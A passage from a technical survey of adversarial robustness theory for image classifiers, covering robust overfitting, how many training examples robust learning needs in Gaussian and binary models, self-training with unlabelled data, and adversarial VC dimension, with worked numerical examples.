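Both results are less informative about real images than this suggests. The upper bound covers only perturbations that stay on the surface, while an ordinary attack can leave it. It is also enormous: with ρ = 0.3, k = 30 and CIFAR-10's measured separation, it is at least 10⁸⁶, even if we ignore a factor of log d in the exponent. The lower bound is of order (2a·√(d/k))^(−k/2), which grows with k only if 2a is below √(k/d). For k = 30 and d = 3,072, that threshold is about 0.1, roughly half of CIFAR-10's measured separation,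 so the lower bound puts no useful constraint on network size there.

### Robust overfitting

Adversarially trained networks have much lower robust error on their training data than on new data, and the difference grows during training. In ordinary deep learning, longer training usually keeps lowering the test error. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that under adversarial training the robust test error is lowest soon after the step size is first reduced, and then rises while the robust training loss continues to fall. They called this robust overfitting.

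| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

A lack of parameters cannot explain the rise in robust error, because the same network had a lower robust error earlier in the run. Rice and colleagues did reduce both the lowest and the final robust error by widening their CIFAR-10 networks, but the final error remained well above the lowest at every width.

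Stopping training early prevented most of the damage. With 1,000 training images held out to decide when to stop, a smaller network reached a robust error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at its best point. With early stopping, plain adversarial training also matched TRADES, a newer method that had seemed clearly better. Penalties on the weights and two ways of altering the training images did no better than early stopping alone. Only adding 500,000 images labelled by another classifier gave a clear improvement, lowering the best robust error to 40.2%.

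These figures are now out of date. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison has a robust error of about 25% at the same radius. Later work also reduced the overfitting itself. In 2021, Chen and colleagues did this by smoothing the network during training. In 2022, Yu and colleagues identified which adversarial examples cause the overfitting and changed how training treats them.

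### From the law of robustness to robust error on new data

Bubeck and Sellke left open how training error, the Lipschitz constant and robust error on new data are related. More, Das and colleagues (2026) study this question for squared loss in *Does Order Matter*. They define the robust loss at an input as the largest squared error within distance r of it, and consider functions with Lipschitz constant L whose training error is ε below the noise level σ².

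Moving an input by r changes the output by at most L·r, so the robust training error is at most (√(σ² − ε) + L·r)². On new data no function can have an error below σ², with or without an adversary. Therefore

robust error on new data − robust training error ≥ σ² − (√(σ² − ε) + L·r)²

In the earlier example with 10% of the labels flipped (σ² = 0.36), suppose a function with L = 1 fits every training label exactly. At r = 0.1, its robust training error is at most 0.01, but its robust error on new data is at least 0.36. So a smooth function that has memorised noise can be almost perfectly robust on its training set and still do badly on new inputs.

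More and colleagues then derive an upper bound on the same difference, using the Rademacher complexity of the robust loss. Over all functions with Lipschitz constant L on a bounded region, the adversary raises this complexity by at most a constant factor. They conclude that L must be at least of order n^(1/d), the same rate that Wu and colleagues found without an adversary.

The result changes when they consider only functions whose robust loss on new data is small, which they see as closer to what training actually produces. For these, the bound is

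L ≥ order of Δ / ( r·√(σ² − ε) + D·n^(−1/d) + r·√Δ )

where D is the diameter of the input region and Δ is ε minus terms that shrink as n grows. This bound depends on r, and More and colleagues take that as their main finding. But r appears only in the denominator, so a stronger adversary makes the bound weaker. With σ² = ε = 0.36 and r = 0.1, it levels off at about L = 6 however large n becomes. The bound of Wu and colleagues covers every function that fits below the noise level, including these, and it keeps growing with n. The new bound is therefore never stronger than theirs, apart from constants.

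It also requires Δ to be positive, which in high dimensions would take an unrealistic number of examples. One of the terms subtracted from ε is a constant times n^(−1/d), and n^(−1/d) is 0.996 for n = 50,000 and d = 3,072. Even if the constant were only 2, making Δ positive at ε = 0.36 would require more than 10^2000 examples.

These bounds do not include the number of parameters. More and colleagues note that including it would require a further assumption about the data, such as isoperimetry. They also leave experiments and the losses normally used for classification to later work.

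A small robust error on new data does not always imply a small Lipschitz constant, although Bubeck and Sellke had hoped it would. The steep ramp from the previous section is a counterexample if every input is −1 or +1.

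## Does robust learning need more examples than ordinary learning?

Even if a network is large enough to represent a robust classifier, a learner still has to find that classifier from a limited number of examples. Schmidt and colleagues studied how many examples this takes for two simple distributions. In the first, robustness multiplies the number by roughly √d, whatever the learning method. In the second, linear classifiers need a similar increase, but adding one simple nonlinear step removes the need for extra examples.

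### Two Gaussian clusters

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = yθ + noise

where θ is a fixed vector of length √d that the learner does not know. The noise in each coordinate is an independent Gaussian with standard deviation s, which is of order d^(1/4).

For example, let d = 10⁶, roughly the number of values in a colour photograph of 580 by 580 pixels. Let s = 20, and suppose that every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1. Each coordinate of an input then contains a signal of size 1 and noise of size 20, so a single coordinate is almost useless for predicting the label. Someone who knew θ could still predict the label almost perfectly by combining all the coordinates into the score θ·x, which averages 1,000,000 for plus inputs and −1,000,000 for minus inputs, with a standard deviation of only 20,000.

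A learner with a single example (x₁, y₁) can use w = y₁x₁ in place of θ and classify a new input by the sign of w·x. This w is θ plus noise. The noise mostly cancels in the sum w·θ, so the score of a plus input still averages about 1,000,000. But w is about 20 times as long as θ, so noise in the new input affects the score more, raising its standard deviation to about 400,000. The sign is wrong only when noise shifts the score by more than 2.5 standard deviations in the wrong direction, so the error rate on unperturbed inputs is about 0.6%.

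In general, the average score is about d and its standard deviation is about s²√d, so their ratio is √d/s². Schmidt and colleagues chose a spread s that grows in proportion to d^(1/4) so that this ratio stays constant and one example is enough in any dimension.

### What an attack costs

With n examples, the natural choice for w is the average of y₁x₁, …, yₙxₙ. It equals θ plus noise with a standard deviation of s/√n in each coordinate.

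An adversary with ℓ∞ radius r can change every coordinate by up to r. To lower the score of a plus input, the adversary moves each coordinate against the sign of its weight. The score then falls by

r · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

With one example, the absolute weights in the worked example add up to about 16 million. At r = 1/4 the attack lowers the score by 4 million, four times the score's average value, because its contributions all have the same sign. The random noise in each coordinate is 80 times as large as the attack's perturbation, but it moves the score by only about 0.4 million because its contributions have random signs and mostly cancel.

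Nearly all of the 16 million comes from the noise in the training example. If w were exactly θ, the absolute weights would add up to 1 million, and the attack would lower the average score by 250,000, to 750,000, which is still 37 standard deviations above zero. So a very robust classifier exists, and the difficulty is learning it.

In *Kernels, Data & Physics*, lecture notes on the same model, Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues (2023) attribute the need for more examples to this interaction between the perturbation and the sampling noise. While the noise dominates the weights, the weights' absolute values sum to about 0.8·d·s/√n. The attack lowers the score by r times this sum, which is less than the average score d only if 0.8·r·s/√n is below 1, so n must be at least about 0.64·r²s². With s of order d^(1/4), this minimum is of order r²√d, which is about 60 for d = 10⁶ and r = 1/4.

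This figure of 60 omits constants. For a linear classifier in this model, Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, give an exact formula. The robust error is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds

(w·θ − r·‖w‖₁) / (s·‖w‖₂)

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖w‖₂ is the length of w. For the worked example it gives the following values.

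| Examples n | Standard error | Score lost to the attack | Robust error at r = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 4.0 million | nearly 100% |
| 4 | below 0.001% | 2.0 million | nearly 100% |
| 16 | below 0.001% | 1.02 million | 57% |
| 26 | below 0.001% | 0.81 million | 0.9% |

The averaged example therefore needs 26 examples to bring its robust error below 1%, and one to bring its standard error below 1%. With four examples, its standard error is almost zero, but its robust error is higher than the 50% of a classifier that always answers "plus".

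Schmidt and colleagues prove that 64r²√d examples are enough for a robust error of 1% when r is between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, and that one example is enough when r is smaller. Their theorem requires the spread s to be at most d^(1/4)/32. For d = 10⁶ and r = 1/4, that limit is about 1 and the theorem gives a bound of 4,000 examples, although one example already gives a robust classifier at that spread. The theorem is useful for estimating how fast the number of examples grows, but its constants are far too pessimistic to predict the number itself.

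### Why no other method avoids the cost

A cleverer method might extract more from the same examples. Schmidt and colleagues prove that none can do much better. They draw θ at random, with each coordinate from a standard Gaussian, so that its length is close to √d. If

n ≤ r²s² / (8 log d)

then every learning method has a robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, averaged over θ and the training data. With s of order d^(1/4), this means that any method needs on the order of r²√d/log d examples to do noticeably better than a constant answer. The bound covers neural networks as well as linear classifiers, and it allows unlimited computation.

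The proof is based on what someone can know about θ from the training data alone. After n examples, the remaining uncertainty about each coordinate of θ is Gaussian, with variance s²/(s² + n). For s = 20 and n = 1, the variance is 400/401, compared with 1 before any data, so one example barely reduces the uncertainty. The best estimate of θ is the vector μ, the averaged example multiplied by n/(s² + n). Its coordinates have a typical size of √(n/(s² + n)), which is about 0.05 for the same s and n.

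Given the training data, a new plus input is Gaussian with centre μ, and a new minus input is Gaussian with centre −μ and the same spread. If no coordinate of μ is larger than r in absolute value, the adversary can subtract μ from every plus input and add μ to every minus input. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred at zero. A classifier that answers "plus" on 70% of that distribution errs on 30% of the plus inputs and 70% of the minus inputs. The two error rates add up to 100% whatever the split, so the robust error is at least 50%.

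The largest of d Gaussian coordinates is about √(2 log d) times the typical size, so this attack works if √(n/(s² + n)) · √(2 log d) is at most about r. Solving for n gives the bound above, up to a constant.

One example is still enough for ordinary accuracy. Each coordinate of μ is only about 0.05, but μ has a million coordinates, so its length is about 50. The noise in any direction has a standard deviation of 20, so each class centre lies 2.5 standard deviations from the midpoint between the two. Each coordinate carries only a little information about the label, and an ℓ∞ adversary can remove a small amount from every coordinate at once.

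The adversary in this proof uses one fixed perturbation for each class, which depends on the training data but not on the particular input or the learned classifier. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the same perturbation therefore works against every classifier trained on those data. Similarly, adversarial examples made for one neural network often fool another. The bound also applies if nobody attacks individual inputs but the class means shift between training and use. Dan and colleagues state this step as a separate lemma for a general class of norms: a classifier's robust error is at least its standard error after the class means have moved by any vector of size up to r.

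In the worked example, the lower bound's condition on n becomes n ≤ 0.2, which rules out nothing. A sharper form of the theorem, before simplification, shows that every method trained on one example has a robust error of at least 29%, but it gives almost no information about training on two examples. The bound is weak because it requires the perturbation to erase even the largest coordinate of μ. A real adversary could leave a few large coordinates partly intact and still remove most of the signal.

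The exact minimum number of examples can be calculated from a formula for the best robust classifier for two known Gaussians, which Dan and colleagues restate from earlier work by Bhagoji and others. In the worked example, with θ now drawn at random, even the best possible method needs 14 examples for a robust error below 1%, while ordinary learning needs one. This method shrinks each coordinate of μ towards zero by r and discards those smaller than r. The simple average needs at most twice as many examples as the best method.

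Two features of the result limit what it implies for images. First, the gap grows slowly with the dimension. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, r²√d is only about 3.5 at r = 1/4. Second, the bound is an average over all directions of θ, so it applies to a learner that doesn't know beforehand where the signal lies. Schmidt and colleagues note that real images might have less noise than the model assumes, or that a method might work well for the particular θ of real images and badly for most others. Such a method would need prior information. The design of convolutional networks already includes some, and Schmidt and colleagues suggest that building in more could help. The model also assumes a narrow range of noise levels, a restriction that Dan and colleagues later dropped.

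### Binary features

The second distribution is about equally hard for ordinary learning, but its coordinates take only the values +1 and −1. The plus class has a pattern θ of +1s and −1s, and the minus class has the pattern −θ. Each coordinate of an input matches its class pattern with probability 1/2 + q, where q is of order d^(−1/4).

With d = 10⁶ and q = 0.025, each coordinate agrees with the pattern 52.5% of the time. Its average is 0.05 in the direction of the pattern and its standard deviation is close to 1, the same 1-to-20 ratio as in the Gaussian example. Training on one example again gives an error rate of about 0.6% on unperturbed inputs.

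Linear classifiers do badly under attack even when θ is known. The score θ·x averages 2qd = 50,000 for plus inputs, and an attack of radius r can lower it by 1,000,000·r, so the classifier fails once r exceeds 0.05. Schmidt and colleagues prove that for r above 3q, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, even with unlimited data.

At smaller radii, a linear classifier can be robust if most of its weights have the right sign. A single example gets only 52.5% of the signs right. The wrong signs cancel most of the right ones, leaving an average score of 2,500, which an attack of radius 0.0025 reduces to zero. To withstand a radius close to 0.05, the learner must get nearly every sign right. *Adversarially Robust Generalization*, notes by Lala, Sheng and Bepler (2018) from a course taught by Mądry, compares this to telling a slightly biased coin from a fair one. That takes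 on the order of 1/q² tosses, which is of order √d because q is of order d^(−1/4). Formally, a linear classifier needs at least about r²d/log d examples. When r is of the same order as q, this is about √d/log d, similar to the bound for Gaussian clusters.

A nonlinear classifier can avoid the need for extra data by first replacing every coordinate with its sign. The original values are +1 and −1, so a change smaller than 1 can't move a coordinate across zero, and taking signs recovers the original input exactly. The classifier learned from one example then has an error of 0.6% with or without an attack, for every r below 1. This limit of 1 is 20 times the largest radius that any of the linear classifiers in the example could tolerate on average.

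The same step doesn't help with the Gaussian clusters, because their coordinates can take any value and the learner can't tell which part of a coordinate the adversary added. Two distributions can therefore need the same number of examples for ordinary accuracy but differ by a factor of about √d in the number needed for robustness. The binary model also shows that a lower bound for one type of classifier may result from the limits of that type, even when it appears to result from having too few examples.

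### Experiments on images in 2018

Schmidt and colleagues started from a difference between two image datasets. Adversarial training on MNIST gave about 90% robust accuracy on test images, only slightly below the accuracy on the training images. The wide residual network mentioned earlier also fitted its CIFAR-10 training set under attack, but its robust accuracy fell to 47% on test images.

At the time, 47% was the best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that the dataset might be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly. The experiment fits that explanation, but a gap between training and test accuracy can have other causes. Rice and colleagues later found that part of the gap comes from training for too long. Robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 have since risen to about 75%.

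To measure the effect of the amount of data, Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the house-number dataset SVHN, which was especially useful because it has more than 600,000 training images. The subsets started at around 1,000 images and contained equal shares of each class, and each larger subset included the smaller ones. The researchers attacked each network at several ℓ∞ radii, up to 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for SVHN. They wanted to measure what the data allowed rather than how one model performed, so for every subset size and test radius they reported the best accuracy among networks that differed in training radius and, in some cases, network size.

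On all three datasets, models needed many more examples to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it without an attack. The SVHN comparison is the most informative, because robust accuracy kept improving with more images long after standard accuracy had levelled off.

These experiments support the claim that the networks and training methods of 2018 needed more data to be robust. They cannot show that every method does, because the best network in a small collection may be far from the best possible one. They also did not test whether the amount of data needed grows with √d as predicted, which would have required varying the dimension while keeping the task otherwise the same. It is also hard to compare the data needed to reach the same robust and ordinary accuracy, because 80% under attack may be closer to the highest achievable value than 80% without an attack, and the last improvements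 usually take the most data. On CIFAR-10, where no known method exceeded 50% robust accuracy, the experiment could not show how much a larger dataset would help.

Schmidt and colleagues also tested the prediction of the binary model. MNIST images are almost entirely black and white, so they replaced the first layer of the network with a fixed one that applies two functions to each pixel value x:

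ReLU(x − t) and ReLU(1 − x − t)

The first output is zero for nearly black pixels and the second is zero for nearly white ones, so small changes to a black pixel no longer affect the first output, and small changes to a white pixel no longer affect the second. The threshold t was 0.1 for networks trained in the ordinary way and equal to the training radius for adversarially trained networks.

With this thresholding layer, the networks needed significantly fewer examples to reach good robust accuracy. At a radius of 0.1, the layer gave nearly the best robustness then known, without any other change to the architecture or training. The original network could have learned the same filters, so fixing them only narrowed the range of functions the network could represent. MNIST therefore seemed to need so much data for robustness partly because of the architecture. Schmidt and colleagues conjectured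 that many of the successful defences on MNIST worked through this kind of thresholding. When they added the filters to networks for CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values, they saw no significant difference.

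## Is the extra need for examples a fact about robustness or about the data chosen?

The answer differs even between Schmidt and colleagues' two distributions, because one simple nonlinear step removes the extra need for examples in the binary model but not in the Gaussian one. Xiong and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on data and robustness and concluded that robust models generally need more examples, but that the number depends on the distribution. They also note that most of the proofs assume very simple synthetic data. Other researchers have therefore changed the assumptions, mainly about how far apart the classes are and whether every example needs a label.

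### Overlapping classes

Two Gaussian clusters always overlap a little, so even the best classifier makes some errors. Dan and colleagues studied the excess error, which is how much a learned classifier's error exceeds the lowest possible error. Their results cover clusters of any shape and perturbations measured in any norm.

Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1 in every direction, and let m be the distance from each class centre to the midpoint between them. The best standard error is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds m. An adversary can move each centre towards the other, which leaves a shorter distance m_r, and the best robust error is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds m_r. With n examples in d dimensions, the smallest excess errors that a method can guarantee are about

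standard: e^(−m²/2) · d/n

robust: e^(−m_r²/2) · d/n

apart from lower-order factors. For an ℓ2 attack, m_r is m − r. With m = 3 and r = 1, the best standard error is 0.13% and the best robust error is 2.3%. Reaching the same excess error takes about e^2.5, or 12, times as many examples under attack.

But the robust rate for these clusters is the same as the standard rate for clusters whose centres lie 2 from the midpoint. The extra examples are needed because the signal is weaker, and a learner would need them for closer clusters even without an adversary. The factor of 12 also depends on requiring the same absolute excess error in both problems. The exponential factor in each rate is close to that problem's best achievable error, so keeping the excess to a tenth of the best error takes roughly the same number of examples in both.

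How much an attack shrinks the signal depends on how the signal is spread across coordinates. Dan and colleagues compare two pairs of clusters with m = 6, under an ℓ∞ attack of radius 6/√d, or about 0.108 for d = 3,072. In one pair the centres differ in a single coordinate, and in the other they differ by a small amount in every coordinate. The best standard error is about one in a billion for both pairs. The attack barely affects the single-coordinate pair, whose best robust error is about two in a billion. It erases the signal of the other pair, so no classifier can get a robust error below 50% there.

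For large m and r, the robust rate can be slower by a factor exponential in d. This factor is huge only because the standard excess error is exponentially small. The robust excess error is never much above d/n, so robust learning doesn't take exponentially many examples.

These rates apply when n is large compared with d. Dan and colleagues' method inverts an estimated covariance matrix, which takes more than d examples. In Schmidt and colleagues' setting, n is far smaller than d, and the weaker signal explains only a small part of the gap. In the earlier case with a million coordinates, a classifier that averages its training examples needs one example for a standard error below 1% and 26 for a robust error below 1%. If we shrink every coordinate of the signal from 1 to 0.75, as the attack does, and remove the adversary, the classifier needs three examples for an error below 1%. The rest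 of the increase comes from the attack exploiting the sampling noise in the learned weights.

A poor method can also be mistaken for a shortage of data. As n grows, the averaged example approaches the best standard classifier, which need not be the best robust one. In one of Dan and colleagues' simulations, the signal is 1.1 in one coordinate and 0.1 in 49 others, with r = 0.1. By the formula for linear classifiers, the averaged example has a robust error of 20% even with unlimited data, while the best robust classifier has 16%. Dan and colleagues' own method first moves the estimated centre towards zero as far as the adversary could, then computes the weights. Its robust error approaches the best possible as n grows.

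### Separated classes

With Gaussian clusters, the best robust error is always higher than the best standard error, which makes the two problems hard to compare. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, removed this difference by studying data on which some linear classifier makes no robust errors at radius r. The best robust error and the best standard error are then both zero.

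Suppose plus inputs are uniform on the number line between 1 and 2, and minus inputs between −2 and −1. Every threshold between −1 and 1 has zero standard error, but at r = 1 only a threshold at exactly 0 has zero robust error. Suppose a learner puts the threshold halfway between the closest plus and minus examples. With 100 examples, it misses 0 by about 0.01 on average, which gives a robust error of about 0.5%, and halving that error takes twice as many examples. At r = 0.9, any threshold between −0.1 and 0.1 has zero robust error, and the same learner with 100 examples misses this range in fewer than 1 in 10,000 training sets.

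In d dimensions the learner must also learn the direction of the boundary, and only examples close to the edges of the classes determine it exactly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that for every method of learning a linear classifier, and every number n of training examples, there is a distribution on which the average robust error is at least of order d/n, even though its classes are just far enough apart for a linear classifier to have zero robust error. On the same distribution, the maximum-margin classifier, which keeps its boundary as far as possible from the training inputs, has a standard error of order 1/n. The best achievable robust and standard errors are both zero, so a difference between them cannot explain this gap.

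It can disappear when there is room to spare. Let γ be the ℓ2 distance between the boundary and the nearest point that an adversary can reach, and let Δ be the ℓ2 diameter of the set of all such points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a method whose average robust error is at most of order

Δ² / (γ²n)

The algorithm is a perceptron with an attack added. The weights start at zero. For each training example, the algorithm finds the perturbation that lowers the score most. If the perturbed input gets the wrong label, the algorithm adds that input, multiplied by its correct label, to the weights. By a classical result, a perceptron makes at most about (Δ/γ)² such corrections, however many examples it is trained on. The chance that the next example needs a correction therefore falls roughly as (Δ/γ)²/n, where n is the number of training examples.

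Suppose the data have an ℓ2 diameter of 15 and the attack has an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The table gives the number of examples needed for an error of 1%, ignoring constant factors. The larger dimension is that of a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph.

| Task | d = 3,072 | d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning, margin 1 | 22,500 | 22,500 |
| Ordinary learning, margin 0.5 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Robust learning, margin 1 (γ = 0.5) | 102,000 | 102,000 |
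| Robust learning, margin 0.5 (γ = 0), hardest case | 307,000 | 15 million |

When the margin is 1, the attack removes half of it, and robust learning needs about as many examples as ordinary learning with a margin of 0.5. As with the Gaussian clusters, most of the extra need for examples comes from the smaller separation. The dimension matters only when the attack removes the whole margin.

For ℓ∞ attacks, however, the formula depends indirectly on d, because Δ includes the perturbations. An attack of radius 8/255 can add up to 3.5 to the diameter when d = 3,072, and up to 24 when d = 150,528. With γ still at 0.5, the number of examples needed rises from about 137,000 to 619,000.

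The theorem requires a hyperplane that separates the classes with a margin larger than the perturbation size. Distances measured in CIFAR-10 suggest that classes of real photographs are far enough apart, but classes can be far apart without any hyperplane separating them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues extend their upper bound to kernel classifiers, which are linear after a fixed transformation of the inputs. The extra margin must then exist after the transformation, where the effect of a perturbation is harder to control.

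### Examples without labels

A classifier is stable in a neighbourhood if it gives the same label throughout, and checking this doesn't require knowing the correct label. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) shows that the robust error is at most the standard error plus the share of inputs whose predicted label some allowed perturbation can change, and only the standard error depends on the correct labels.

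Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, used an old method called self-training. They trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled examples, used it to label the unlabelled ones, and then trained a new classifier on these "pseudo-labels". For neural networks, they used robust training for the new classifier and included the original labelled examples.

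In the Gaussian example with a million coordinates, a classifier learned from one labelled example is right on 99.4% of new inputs. If it assigns pseudo-labels to 30 unlabelled inputs, it makes 0.2 mistakes on average. Averaging these inputs, each multiplied by its pseudo-label, gives a new classifier with almost as little sampling noise as one averaged from 30 correctly labelled inputs. Even if one pseudo-label is wrong, the new classifier's robust error is about 0.8%. Carmon and colleagues prove that, in general, robustness needs only as many labels as ordinary accuracy does, and the remaining examples can be unlabelled.

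Zhai and colleagues' method for the same model relies even less on labels. It finds the direction in which the unlabelled inputs are most spread out, which is close to the line through the two class centres, and uses one labelled example to decide which end is the plus class. Their proof requires on the order of d unlabelled inputs, while self-training needs only on the order of √d at a fixed radius, because its first classifier already points in roughly the right direction.

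Neither method lowers the total number of examples. With self-training, the example above needs 31 inputs instead of 26 labelled ones. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound rules out any large saving, since a learner with labels for every input could always ignore some of the labels. Carmon and colleagues say that the extra requirement remains and falls entirely on unlabelled data. So robustness in this model still needs many more examples, although they may be much cheaper to collect.

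Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10, taken from the same collection as the original dataset. Robust accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 rose from 55.4% to 62.5%, and accuracy on unaltered images rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. When they trained on the same images without attacks, robust accuracy was 0%, so the extra data improved robustness only when combined with robust training. The selection of images still depended on labels, because a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 had picked out the relevant ones. In the Gaussian analysis, if only half of the unlabelled images belong to the task, training requires twice as many relevant images, and so four times as many in total.

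The house-number dataset SVHN allows a cleaner test, because its 531,000 extra images come with labels that researchers can remove.

| Training data for SVHN | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled images | 75.3% |
| The same and 531,000 unlabelled images | 86.0% |
| All 604,000 images with labels | 86.4% |

Almost all of the gain came from the images themselves. Labels mattered more in Zhai and colleagues' experiments, which used fewer labelled images and, throughout training, used the current model's predictions as labels for the rest. Training on 10,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images gave a robust accuracy of 37.5%. Adding the other 40,000 without labels raised it to 42.5%, and training on all 50,000 with labels raised it to 50.0%.

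Carmon and colleagues' 62.5% was a record at the time. The best figure at this radius has since risen to about 75%, and many recent models train on synthetic images instead of collected ones.

### Can more data do harm?

In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) argue that more training data can make an adversarially trained model worse on unaltered inputs. For Gaussian clusters, they measure performance on these inputs with a linear loss, −y(w·x), and limit each weight to between −W and W. They find that with a weak adversary, the loss falls as the number of training examples, n, grows. When the adversary's strength, r, exceeds the signal, which is the distance of each class centre from zero in a coordinate, the loss eventually rises. When r is slightly below the signal, the loss falls, rises and then falls again.

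That last result depends on an incorrect formula for the trained weights. Let u be the average of yx in one coordinate. Adversarial training picks the weight w that maximises

w·u − r·|w|

If |u| is larger than r, the best weight has size W and the same sign as u. If |u| is smaller than r, every nonzero weight makes the expression negative, so the best weight is 0. The formula in the paper instead gives a weight of size W with the opposite sign to u. With the correct weights, the loss falls steadily whenever r is below the signal, and the middle case disappears. When r is above the signal, the loss still eventually rises, because with more data the learner more reliably gives zero weight to a coordinate the adversary can erase.

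*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) uses the same formula to compare the losses of robust and ordinary models on unaltered inputs. For Gaussian data, the correction halves the gap between these losses but doesn't change when it grows or shrinks. With a signal of 1, noise of 20 and r = 1/4 in each coordinate, the gap widens at least until n reaches 600. In a million dimensions, though, both classifiers label practically every unaltered input correctly by then, so the gap in linear loss can grow without the gap in errors growing.

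Min and colleagues also prove a result about errors themselves, for a toy problem called the Manhattan model. There are N columns, each with a plus point at height μ and a minus point at height −μ. The classifier draws a boundary in each column, at height 0 unless training moves it. Suppose r is larger than 2μ and the training set contains only the plus point of some column. The adversary can push that point below −μ, so robust training lowers the boundary below −μ, and the classifier mislabels the minus point. Every column that appears in the training set ends up with one of its two points mislabeled, while the remaining columns have no errors. With N = 100, the standard error is about 5% after 10 examples, 32% after 100, and close to 50% after 1,000.

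No robust classifier exists for this problem, since the two points in each column are only 2μ apart. Training therefore cannot achieve its goal, and each new column makes the result worse. In the published version of their paper, Min and colleagues acknowledge that perturbations in practice rarely exceed the signal.

Their experiments give some evidence of harm at smaller radii. For a support vector machine on two-dimensional clusters with a signal of 1 in each coordinate, the loss on unaltered inputs kept rising with n at r = 0.7. For a threshold classifier on the number line, the error rose and then fell for r between 0.7 and 1. These radii are still a large fraction of the signal.

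If a robust and accurate classifier exists at a given radius, too little data may be why adversarial training lowers standard accuracy. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) constructed a problem in which one predictor is best for both standard and robust accuracy, yet adversarial training on a limited sample lowers standard accuracy. The loss is convex, so poor optimisation can't explain the drop. Self-training on additional unlabelled data removed the conflict between standard and robust accuracy.

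### Why n appears on both sides

The law of robustness, L ≥ (ε/σ)·√(nd/p), requires a steeper function as n grows, but it applies only to functions that fit the noise in their labels. It therefore does not conflict with Schmidt and colleagues' model, in which a larger n makes robustness possible.

In the earlier example of two Gaussian clusters centred at u and −u, with d = 3,072 and 10% of the labels flipped, σ² = 0.36. Suppose a model with 10 million parameters fits every label exactly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the law requires L to be at least 2.4 for 50,000 examples and 7.4 for 500,000. The bound rises because each new example adds another unpredictable label that the same parameters have to fit.

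A learner that only has to find u can multiply each input by its label and average the results. The flipped labels shorten the signal in this average by a fifth but do not change its direction, and the noise shrinks as n grows. The average is typically about 10 degrees from u after 50 examples and about 1 degree after 5,000. The clipped linear function from the earlier section then predicts the labels down to the noise level with L = 1.6 and 3,072 parameters, however large n is.

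Whether more data helps depends on how closely the model fits it. If the model is large enough and training continues until it has memorised every label, a smooth fit needs more parameters as noisy examples are added, but if training stops near the noise level, the same examples improve the estimate of the signal. A model of fixed size can also memorise only a limited number of labels. By Peter's bound of about nε² parameters, again ignoring constants and logarithms, a model with 10 million parameters can no longer fit these labels exactly once n passes about 77 million. Its training error then has to rise towards the noise level, where the law no longer limits its smoothness.

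Pseudo-labels contain no noise in the law's sense, even where they are wrong, because a fixed classifier always gives the same label to the same input. Adding 500,000 pseudo-labelled images to CIFAR-10 therefore gives the model more inputs without more random labels to memorise. The pseudo-labels can still be hard to fit smoothly if the classifier that produced them gives similar images different labels.

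## Does the gap remain when nothing is assumed about the data?

Schmidt and colleagues found the √d gap for one family of distributions. If a guarantee must hold for every distribution, the number of examples that ordinary learning needs depends on the class of classifiers only through its VC dimension, V. If some member of the class makes no errors, on the order of V/β examples are enough to give an error of at most β with high probability, and some distributions require that many. If no member is perfect, getting within β of the lowest error in the class requires on the order of V/β² examples.

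In 2019, the best general bound on the number of examples needed for robust learning was exponential in V. Two papers from August and September 2026 lowered it to the number needed for ordinary learning, up to a constant factor.

### Linear classifiers

For linear classifiers in d dimensions, V is d + 1. *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) defines the adversarial VC dimension as the largest number of labelled examples on which the class can produce every possible pattern of robust errors. For linear classifiers, this is still d + 1, whichever norm limits the attack.

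To see why, we can describe each classifier by d weights and a threshold, scaled so that an input's score is its distance from the boundary in the attack's norm. The distance is positive if the input is on the correct side and negative otherwise. The classifier is robustly correct where this signed distance exceeds r. For k fixed examples, the k signed distances are a linear function of the weights and threshold, so all possible lists of these distances lie in a subspace of dimension at most d + 1. An adversary only subtracts r from every distance.

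If k is larger than d + 1, some nonzero list w is at right angles to that subspace, and we can choose its sign so that its entries add up to at least zero. If we subtract r from every distance in any list of distances, the inner product of the result with w is −r times the sum of w's entries, which is never positive. A list with the same pattern of signs as w would have a positive inner product with w, so that pattern never occurs, with or without an adversary.

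A learner can therefore choose the linear classifier with the fewest robust errors on its training set. By the standard proof, on the order of d/β² examples suffice, up to a logarithmic factor, as in ordinary learning.

This is compatible with a large gap on Gaussian clusters. In the earlier example with a million coordinates, the worst-case guarantee for β = 1% requires about 10 billion examples, ignoring constants, with or without an attack. The clusters needed one example for ordinary accuracy and 14 for robust accuracy, so an adversary can make an easy problem require many times more data without making it as hard as the worst case.

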